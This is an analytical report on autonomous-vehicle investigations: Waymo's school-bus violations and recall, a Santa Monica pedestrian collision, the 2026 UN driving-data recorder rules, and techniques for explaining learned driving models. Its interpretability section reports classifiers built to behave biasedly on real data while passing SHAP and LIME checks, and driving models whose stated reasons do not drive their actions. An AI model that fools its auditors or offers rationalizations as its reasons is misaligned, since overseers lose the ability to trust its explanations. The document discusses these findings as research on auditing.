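The NTSB had not determined a cause when the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), and it has still published only preliminary findings. The headline is partly right, because the agent's answer was wrong and the car moved off after receiving it. But according to McNamara's letter, an agent only gives advice, which the software can use or reject. The software also settles most of its questions before anyone replies.

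Investigators could test how much the agent's answer mattered by rerunning the encounter twice, once with "Yes" in place of "No" and once with no reply. If the car stayed stopped in the first test and drove off in the second, the agent would have failed to correct a mistake the software was going to make anyway. The NTSB has not reported such a test.

It is also unclear why the software sent the question to an agent. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The car had already stopped, which suggests that some part of the software was treating the bus as a reason to wait. McNamara says the software contacts an agent in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, so the request alone does not show how uncertain it was. The question also covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and the software may have been uncertain about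 either. Stored confidence values for each would distinguish these possibilities, but the NTSB has not published any.

The agent's "No" is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could mean "this is not a school bus" or "its signals are off". The NTSB has not described what was on the agent's screen. Three vehicles drove between the bus and the waiting car, and one of them may have blocked the view. The agent may also have seen traffic flowing past and assumed the bus was about to leave, or chosen the wrong reply. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers, though nobody has shown that it did here.

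Waymo could narrow down the cause of the mistake with little effort. It already trains agents with playbacks of real events, so it could show this one to twenty other agents without telling them the outcome. If most answered "No", the problem would lie in the picture or the question. If nearly all answered "Yes", the mistake would look like one person's slip.

### The recall and its explanation

The January incident was one of many. The dates below come mainly from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and NHTSA's files.

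| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software version it will later recall; most cars get it in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while pupils are getting off |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin |
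| 1 December | Austin's school district records another incident |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles, with the November fix as the remedy |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more incidents occur in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while buses pick up and drop off pupils. In an email that NHTSA published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, head of its defects office, asked whether the company had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

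According to Waymo's recall report, the software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The August version changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was stopping or waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fix made waiting for a bus with active signals more important than clearing the way.

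This explanation identifies the internal state that made the cars move and the change that produced it, but not why Waymo's tests missed the problem before the August release. The report also includes no data that outsiders could use to check the explanation. One good check would be to replay the autumn encounters with the August version and the one before it, to see whether only the newer software drove on.

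Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was old, Waymo had either failed to notice it or failed to act. If it was new, the company's safe miles on earlier software had been a poor guide to how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo reported that it was new. But when NHTSA opened its investigation, it judged from Waymo's mileage and its discussions with the company that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

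### Different causes, same violation

The recall explanation does not fit the 12 January incident very well. Waymo had installed the fix by then, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software had determined that the car was blocking the bus. The car drove on after an agent answered that there was no school bus with active signals. A rule that makes the car wait for such a bus would have no effect once the software had accepted that answer.

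The Atlanta incident may have had yet another cause. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, while the stop arm was on the left. TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo first said the bus had partly blocked a driveway and the car had not detected the bus's signals. That would be a failure of perception, whereas the recall report attributes the recalled fault to prediction. The recall report dates the first known case of that fault to the same day, 22 September, but this may be a separate event. The report names no city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped first.

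In each case, a camera on the bus would record much the same scene of a Waymo car passing an extended stop arm. Explaining one incident means finding the states and inputs that led to it. To explain the pattern, investigators have to do this for every incident, group the incidents by cause and count the incidents in each group. The violations may have continued because the fix addressed one cause and left others in place, because it did not fully work, or because a later software version introduced a new fault.

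In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the material needed to sort the incidents. For each one, Waymo had to supply the software version, the time of any request to remote assistance and all video of the remote agent's involvement. It also had to supply video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, with "a brief explanation" of the car's decision. If these did not make the car's behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of anything else in perception or planning that had influenced it.

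The brief explanation is Waymo's own account, given after the fact, and Waymo has an interest in the outcome. The renderings make it more useful because NHTSA can compare it with what the software had predicted and planned. If Waymo said a car acted to avoid blocking the bus, for example, the predictions should show the bus about to move into the car's path. The software version matters because the fix reached the cars gradually over 13 days in November, so the date alone would not show whether a car had it.

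### What the bus cameras could count

Much of the evidence came from outside the cars. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media, after a local television station showed a video of it. The bus in the January incident had several external cameras, including some that photograph vehicles passing the stop arms. Koopman thinks most reports came from Austin because its buses have such cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car.

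Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, whose school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents. The cars may have behaved better there, or nobody may have recorded their violations. Waymo could find out by searching its logs for every encounter with a stopped school bus, and its own monitoring had already detected the 5 mph case, which produced no citation. A school district could count only the violations that a camera or a witness had caught.

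The published figures measure different things:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Violations by late November 2025 | 19 |
| Atlanta public schools | Violations | 6 |
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the recalled fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| NHTSA | Austin citations listed in its November 2026 query | 8 |
| NHTSA | All incidents it knows of | Confidential |

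Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the Austin and Atlanta totals. One of the Austin cars stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. The last two rows come from *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the regulator's filing.

### The recall query of November 2026

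NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The regulator says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the violations, but weaker evidence about whether it helped, because the periods before and after it may differ greatly in length. If Waymo is right that the fault first appeared on 22 September, the earlier period lasted only eight weeks.

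Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the next thirty weeks of school. Sixty percent of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1. The rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure, because the number of cars and the places where they drive also change. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had. Calculating the rate also requires the total number of incidents, which is confidential.

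Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo said in response to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, the cars have probably improved. But police issue a citation only if someone records the violation and they act on it, and the period includes the summer holidays.

The same gap affects comparisons with human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying school-bus laws, while he says the company maintained that its cars had been better from the start. Five other vehicles and one Waymo car passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, but one stop is far too small a sample to settle the question, and most of the traffic was not Waymo's.

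Records of remote assistance can also be hard for the public to obtain. Markey had asked for details of any crash or near miss to which an agent's advice contributed. In a reply dated five weeks after the January incident, McNamara declined to provide them in a letter that might become public, and classed incident-level logs as confidential business information. The public learned of the agent's "No" from the NTSB two weeks later.

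### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Austin incident, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into 24th Street, where it was travelling at 17 mph. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

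Investigators had video from the car and from a school security camera. The preliminary report gives the car's speed as it approached, but not its speed when it hit her.

Waymo used its data to argue that a human driver would have hit the girl at a higher speed. This is plausible, because software can start braking sooner than a person. But the comparison depends on what the hypothetical human driver does before the child appears. In the table below, which uses invented figures, a child steps out 7 metres ahead and stays in the car's path, and every driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared after reacting.

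| Driver | Speed on approach | Reaction time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 8 mph |
| Person | 17 mph | 1 second | 17 mph |
| More cautious person | 12 mph | 1 second | 5 mph |

The first driver hits the child before braking. The second reacts just as slowly but is driving slower, and so does less harm than the software. A comparison that starts every driver at 17 mph therefore tests braking but leaves out the decision to drive at that speed past a line of cars outside a school.

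NHTSA focuses on that decision in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), asking whether the car showed appropriate caution given that children were arriving and a crossing guard was nearby. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before it. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going inside the slower zone.

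To check Waymo's claim, an outsider would need to know when the girl first became visible, when the brakes came on, how fast the car was going at impact and what assumptions went into the model of a human driver. The school's camera may provide a rough independent check on the first three. The car's sensor data would be more precise, and NHTSA has asked for video, planned paths and predictions, as it did for the school buses. The agency's public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are apparently redacted.

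## The 2026 UN rules on what driverless vehicles must record

To investigate the school-bus violations, NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version, planned path and remote-assistance records behind each incident. A regulator can obtain these records only if the company has kept them. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which require each vehicle to carry a recorder called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* says the recorder is meant to keep safety-relevant data available for oversight.

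The forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members generally approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it and accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include China and the United States, which lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

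### When and where the rules apply

Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the United Nations' members object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the text on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to do so. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. A country can accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it yet.

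Even then, domestic law decides whether a carmaker must follow it. The EU, for example, keeps a list of compulsory UN regulations, and the European Commission planned to use that list to make an earlier UN rule on automated driving, Regulation 157, compulsory.

GTR 26 depends even more on national decisions. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a member that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing. American carmakers therefore do not have to fit the recorder unless NHTSA writes its own rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, urged the government to vote for the text but listed 22 pages of concerns in the same letter.

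### From a list of events to a short recording

Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver is ready to take over. It introduced the DSSAD as a list of time-stamped events. Investigators could use this list to find out whether the person or the system had been driving, and which software version was installed. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 entries with roughly six months of use. By contrast, the UN standard for event data recorders leaves out the date, time and location of a crash, according to UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum.

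The 2026 recorder keeps the list and adds a detailed recording around certain events. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes UN working group papers, describes both in its account of April 2026 guidance.

| | Regulation 157 | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Those with automated lane keeping | Cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheelers with an ADS |
| Time-stamped events | System on or off, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, serious failures | Include system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, fallback responses |
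| Data series around a trigger, such as a collision | None | Include vehicle dynamics and sensor information |
| Camera images | None | Mandatory, from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after |

A fallback response is what the system does when it can no longer drive normally, such as pulling over. The image window comes from an April 2026 correction to the draft, which filled a blank field with the word "Mandatory". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the June text changed some recording specifications again, so the draft's 7 seconds are a good guide to the final figure but may not match it.

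In Tempe, Uber's radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so such a recorder, which covers the 7 seconds before impact, would have captured every change in her label. In San Francisco, the Cruise car moved off 1.83 seconds after hitting the woman and came to its final stop at 8.8 seconds. The recording would have ended 7 seconds after impact, missing the last 1.8 seconds but capturing most of the dragging. The video Cruise gave police that night was as long as the recorder's full 14-second window but ended before the dragging began, and a window fixed by law would prevent a company from choosing which seconds to include.

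The recorder would have been much less useful in Austin, where a Waymo car passed a school bus in January 2026. The car hit nothing, and there is no evidence that it switched itself off or began a fallback response, so the event list might have shown only an ordinary trip.

The new rules do not cover crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), because a human must supervise those systems. For such systems, the working group is separately drafting changes to the event data recorder that would add data about driver-assistance features.

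TRL, a British transport research company, argues in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that the record can settle who was legally liable by confirming whether the automated driving system (ADS) was in control. It adds that the detailed recording helps answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?". Explaining why the system responded as it did requires data from inside the software, and the rules cover only part of that data. In February 2026 the working group approved a definition of "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs. A stored list of objects would show whether the software had noticed a pedestrian, but not why it mislabelled that person.

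### Who can read the data, and for how long

Draft guidance for applying the rules would make data stored in the car or on a company's server retrievable through an electronic interface that follows a public standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that the car's display must show when the automated system was switched on and off, although data-protection law may restrict who sees the exact times. An owner accused of causing a crash could then check the basic facts without the manufacturer's help. The drafters hope the guidance will be adopted in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

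A public interface makes the data readable but doesn't settle who may legally read it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained in February that the draft GTR would give access to "authorized entities" but did not specify who they were, what legal process they had to follow or what would prevent misuse. It was especially worried about location data appearing on a car's screen. These objections are reasonable because a record detailed enough to reconstruct a crash can also reveal where someone went.

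The Alliance also worried about lawsuits. The draft said that an ADS "shall not cause collisions", and American courts let each side demand documents from the other, so a plaintiff could use a company's own records to show that it had broken an absolute rule. The Alliance wanted NHTSA to prevent parties from using internal safety analyses as admissions in court. This protection might encourage engineers to write frankly about risks, but it would also weaken the evidence available to people like the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case.

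In a paper on heavy vehicles, carmakers assume that the recorder will keep detailed recordings for several months. The April guidance also covers security, but GlobalAutoRegs mentions neither a hash chain nor any duty to deposit a hash with an outside body. A recording must also survive the crash, but in February the working group, which handles both types of recorder, had still not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage.

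### Near misses and false alarms

A recorder triggered only by a collision misses earlier near misses that might have warned of it. By October 2025 the working group was considering a trigger that would start a recording when the time to collision became dangerously low. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

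Two trade bodies, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for suppliers, submitted a joint position on the trigger. GlobalAutoRegs dates the submission to 31 October 2025. By March 2026 the working group had postponed near misses to a second phase, saying it still needed to clarify what they were and how recording them would improve safety.

The European Commission has since produced some evidence that the measure is informative. In October 2026 it presented tests on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded ordinary people driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that time to collision scored 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. A score of 0.832 means that if one crash and one stretch of normal driving are chosen at random, the measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 83 times in 100, compared with 50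 for guessing.

That is a fairly good result, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that even a small rate of false alarms quickly fills a recorder. In 2016 Brian Krzanich, then chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, estimated that a self-driving car's cameras would produce 20 to 60 megabytes a second and its lidar 10 to 70. The table uses the upper figures, 130 megabytes a second in total, for a car that drives 8.5 hours a day. The assumed near-miss trigger fires wrongly in 1 percent of the minutes driven, or about five times a day.

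| What the car keeps | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One 14-second window | 130 MB × 14 | 1.8 GB |
| One day, complete | 130 MB × 30,600 seconds | 4.0 TB |
| Six months, complete | 4.0 TB × 182 days | About 720 TB |
| Six months of false alarms only | 1.8 GB × 5 × 182 days | About 1.7 TB |

Storing everything for six months is not feasible on a device inside a car. Storing the false alarms would take about the capacity of a large consumer hard drive, an expense that would matter little for a robotaxi but more for a cheap family car. The UN rules also require much less storage than this, because they do not require every sensor's raw output and manufacturers can compress images. Newer robotaxis, however, carry more sensors than Krzanich probably had in mind.

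Images take up nearly all of the storage. A hundred measurements of 4 bytes each, taken ten times a second for 14 seconds, need only 56 kilobytes. In the parallel dispute over event data recorders, the working group chose ten readings a second over two. Regulators had wanted the higher rate for reconstructing accidents, while manufacturers had opposed it as a burden to implement. The extra storage is trivial, so the burden may lie in redesigning and retesting components.

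OICA and CLEPA have a stronger case on trucks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarizes their argument that three existing triggers for heavy vehicles, including sudden deceleration and the vehicle's last stop, are unreliable signs of a crash. They say sudden deceleration would trigger recording too often for a recorder that has to keep its data for months. If the recorder overwrites the oldest data when full, as the ethical black box does, a series of hard stops could erase the crash data that investigators need. The two bodies would rely on a detected collision plus either an optional trigger from the airbag system or a new independent one.

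Time to collision has another weakness when the car calculates it from its own predictions. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software did not predict that Herzberg would enter the car's path. If she had stopped just short of the car before then, the software might not have registered a near miss. A trigger based on the measured distance and movement of nearby objects would depend less on the software's predictions, but it would also fire for every pedestrian walking briskly towards a kerb.

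### The EU AI Act does not fill the gap

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It does not apply directly to autonomous weapons or to automated driving systems approved as part of a vehicle. The driving systems fall outside it because Article 2 largely exempts products that the EU regulates under certain older laws, including its laws on the approval of motor vehicles. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including logging, into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

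The exemption for weapons is broader. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. Armed forces' records depend on military and national rules.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses, such as software for evaluating workers, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The recording duties for an approved vehicle's driving software come from vehicle law, including the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which the Commission amended in March 2026. Article 12 will not apply directly to that software on either date.

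### Reports in the United States, a recorder in China

The United States relies on companies to report crashes. NHTSA's reporting order covers automated driving systems and the more capable driver-assistance systems, but it does not specify what a vehicle must record. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the scheme for three years, with lighter requirements focused on safety-critical information. Such reports can leave out what the cameras recorded, as Cruise's first two did.

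The GTR imposes its own reporting duties, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears its members would have to report the same crash twice. It also thinks the thresholds are too low, because an injury that needs "medical attention" could be one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, and a car that needs towing may have only a damaged sensor. NHTSA is separately preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on capturing and reporting data, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

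China has gone further than either the UN or the United States. Its mandatory recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, has applied to new types of vehicle since 1 January 2026, a year before Regulation 185 is due to take effect. China has also been writing a broader national regulation on automated driving. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), its delegate told a UN meeting in January that this text was based on the draft GTR but was more detailed.

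### What a complete audit trail would hold

The next table lists what a recorder would need to store to answer all four questions, based on the earlier investigations, and compares that list with the UN rules as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs. The summaries are short, so the annex may require items they do not mention.

| Record | Place in the 2026 UN rules | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
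| Times when the system or a person took control | Named | What happened |
| Speed and other vehicle movements around a trigger | Named | What happened |
| Camera images around a trigger | Mandatory | What happened; why the system reached that state |
| Raw data from all sensors | Some sensor information named | Why the system reached that state |
| Objects the software detected | Definition approved | Which internal state led to the action |
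| Predicted paths, candidate actions and their scores | Not named | Which internal state led to the action |
| Software version | Not named, though Regulation 157 required it | Why the system reached that state |
| Map version | Not named | Why the system reached that state |
| Messages to and from remote staff, and their screens | Not named; remote assistance is on the agenda for the second phase | What happened; why the system reached that state |
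| Clock accuracy and faults | Time stamps named; wording agreed on power and communication failures | What happened |
| Reasons for design choices, tests and approvals | In documents outside the recorder | Why people built and used it that way |

Some of the less obvious items have already affected what investigators could learn. Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of a lane, so the car did not register that it was already where it was meant to stop. An investigator who tested the software with a corrected map would not see the same behaviour. In Tempe, Uber's log could not show whether the car had begun its final slowdown before the operator took the wheel, because of a communication delay. Logging the delay on each channel might have established the order.

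Candidate actions matter because a planner usually compares several. If it scores a full stop at 0.81 and a gentle slowdown at 0.80, it picks the stop. A log of only the chosen path makes the stop look like a firm decision, even though a tiny change in the input would have reversed it. Investigators could recover the scores later by replaying the event, but only with the right software, map and sensor data.

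A different part of the rules covers the reasons for design choices. A manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The Alliance objects that such a document reveals design choices and the reasons for them. The public record of the Cruise crash lacked this information because the company had redacted it. A regulator that had approved the vehicle would already have the explanation, even if the public did not.

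However, a safety case is an argument made before the vehicle goes on sale, and it may be wrong. The rules require a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", but the Alliance notes that they do not define how to measure this. Waymo's claim about the Santa Monica collision had the same problem.

The middle rows of the table are hardest to fill for end-to-end models. In a paper presented at a UN meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Japan warned that it is difficult to see how these systems decide, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the problems first, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the rules.

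A new UN group has taken on that work and responsibility for the DSSAD. It first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which must be technology neutral. A duty to store object lists would fit modular systems much better than end-to-end ones. The group could instead require manufacturers to be able to reproduce any recorded decision, however their software is built, and let them work out what data they need to do so.

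## Learned driving systems and the reasons they give

In October 2026 Japan warned the UN that end-to-end systems make the root cause of an accident hard to find. It would be hard to find even if the car recorded everything. By default, the model in Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) splits each camera image into 160 pieces. Suppose a model of this kind processes sixteen images at a time and represents each piece as 4,000 numbers at each of 30 layers. It would then produce about 300 million activations for a single decision, none with a readable label like the "bicycle" in Uber's log.

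Debugging research has mostly avoided learned driving systems that lack separate modules. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) covered only modular systems, partly because many existing techniques need access to separate modules. Other researchers have tried to extract explanations from trained networks, or have built driving models that output written reasons as they drive.

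### Heat maps and feature scores

The simplest kind of heat map, known as a saliency map, highlights the pixels that would change the output most if they became slightly brighter or darker. In the invented case of the car that braked for a tree's shadow, investigators would hope to see a bright patch over the shadow.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check on saliency maps. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change a great deal. Some methods passed, but a popular one, guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, still tracing the outlines of objects. Those maps would look convincing to an investigator, because people also look for objects. Passing the check shows that a map depends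 on what the network learned, but does not prove that the map is faithful.

Many newer networks calculate attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) cites work by Jain and Wallace showing that these weights often fail to match what caused the output, which makes them unreliable as explanations.

Feature attribution gives each input a score. The best-known method, SHAP, averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a shadow and glare from the low sun together make the car brake at 80 percent. With only the shadow it brakes at 50 percent, with only the glare at 10 percent, and with neither it does not brake. The shadow raises the braking by 50 points when added first and by 70 when added after the glare, so it scores 60. The glare raises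 it by 10 points when added first and by 30 when added after the shadow, so it scores 20. The two scores add up to the full 80 points.

The scores depend on what "without the shadow" means. If the software paints a grey patch over the shadow, it may create an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response would then be poor evidence of how it handles real roads. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that decided by race on real data but gave unbiased results on the artificial inputs that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test with. Neither method reliably exposed the bias. Temel adds that both methods explain one output at a time, while a robot makes hundreds of linked decisions a second, so neither can reconstruct the sequence that led to an accident.

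### Replay and counterfactual tests

Investigators can instead change the input, rerun the whole system and watch what it does. Before they change anything, however, they need to reproduce the original decision, and an exact replay has several conditions:

| What must match | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Software, weights, map and settings | An update may have removed the fault |
| Every input, in its original order and timing | A late lidar reading can change the decision |
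| The system's memory when the replay begins | Many models also use the previous few seconds |
| Random numbers | Some planners, including Alpamayo's, start from random noise |
| Arithmetic | Different chips can round the same sum differently |

Researchers can meet these conditions in a simulator. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber AV Labs studied three driving models that write reasons. To check their setup, they fed each model's own text back into it and fixed the random numbers. In all 24 experiments, the model predicted exactly the same path as before.

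Those tests repeated single decisions. To learn whether a car would still have crashed, investigators need a simulator that generates new camera images as the car takes a different path. Shaw and colleagues note that a driving system may run each module thousands of times in one scenario, with every output affecting the next input. Small differences can therefore grow. Nguyen and colleagues fed one simulated car its own text and let it drive on. After 5.9 seconds it was an average of 0.6 metres behind the original run, where an exact replay would have left no gap. On a real road, weather and other people add variation that nobody can repeat.

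Once investigators can replay a crash, they can look for the conditions that would reproduce it or the changes that would prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows that these can differ. In its example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with several obstacles, and the car hits obstacle 6.

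| Obstacles left on the track | Does the same crash happen? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient cause because they reproduce the crash on their own and no smaller subset of them does. Obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are another. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary cause because removing both prevents the crash, but removing only one does not. An investigator who removed one obstacle at a time would wrongly rule out both 1 and 3, just as someone could wrongly rule out both robots that ordered the conveyor belt to start.

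In October 2026, Yaacov and colleagues reported testing a search for necessary causes in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive. They generated 100 crashes on each of 15 track designs, with 15 to 19 obstacles. Trying every combination in order of size took between 159 and 3,169 simulation runs, depending on the setting. Their method first estimates each obstacle's influence from 50 random trials, then removes the most influential ones first. It needed fewer runs in every setting, but the reduction ranged from about 5 percent to more than 75 percent.

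They then used the necessary causes to look for a small change to each scene that would avoid the crash. With a limit of 400 runs, this always worked in LiteRacer. Random changes also always worked there, but they altered the scene more. In the harder MetaDrive scenes, the search worked most of the time, and more often than random changes or a competing method. The search does not examine the inside of the network, so it can identify which obstacles mattered but not why the network steered as it did. It also assumes that the same scene always produces the same result.

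Investigators of a real crash have no list of obstacles to switch off, so they would have to edit the recorded images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is practical. The team removed objects, along with their shadows and reflections, from up to four camera views. Five people rated a sample of the edits 4.61 out of 5 on average. The team still had to check every edit, because traces such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights could reveal that something had been there.

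### Braking on the wrong cue

Counterfactual tests are especially useful for detecting causal confusion, in which a model acts on something that merely accompanies the right action. In 2019 Pim de Haan and colleagues gave the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person, using images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the person brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on rather than when a pedestrian steps out. It scores well on recorded drives, but on the road the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network may never start braking.

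A log of this car's inputs and commands on a recorded drive would look normal, with a pedestrian in view and the brakes on. To find the fault, investigators would have to edit the pedestrian out of the recording and then, separately, the light.

In current models, the misleading cue is often the car's own recent motion. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 samples from real drives, leaving out different inputs each time. One model received the car's speed, recent movements and route as text, but no camera images, and was not trained to write reasons. It planned at least as well as a model with all the inputs. This can happen because a car that has been slowing down usually keeps slowing down. Relying on recent motion fails when something unexpected happens, which is also when crashes are likely.

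Song and colleagues found that training without written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing speed, history and route data lowered them a lot. They concluded that the reasoning was a by-product. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether any one of them uses its own text. Researchers have to change the text inside a single model to test that.

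Correct answers about causes don't show that a model plans well, either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affected the car and which, like a van parked out of its way, did not. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, against 45.8 percent for guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, partly because the test counted unreadable answers as wrong. Across the models, these scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths.

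### Models that write their reasons

In 2018, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which depend on the internal state of the controller that drives the car, from rationalizations, which only justify what the car did. They tried to produce introspective explanations by making a text generator focus on the same parts of the image as the controller. This tied the text to the controller's attention, but Jain and Wallace's work suggests that attention may not be what caused the action.

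Newer systems use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and produces both text and a driving path. The text, which states a reason for the path, usually comes first, but the path may not depend on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that some produce both from the same visual features, with neither depending on the other. For example, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate component writes OneVL's text, so corrupting the text could not change the path. In Kim's terms, the text is a rationalization even when it is correct.

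Nvidia's Alpamayo models connect the reason they give to the path they plan. Camera images and the car's recent motion enter a network called Cosmos-Reason, which writes a short reason, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a path for about the next six seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a total time of 99 milliseconds per cycle, including 70 milliseconds to write the reason.

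*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert draws on everything the first network has stored, which includes the stated reason and representations of the images, the car's motion and the instructions. The action expert can therefore base the path on the stated reason or directly on the images.

### Where Alpamayo's reasons come from

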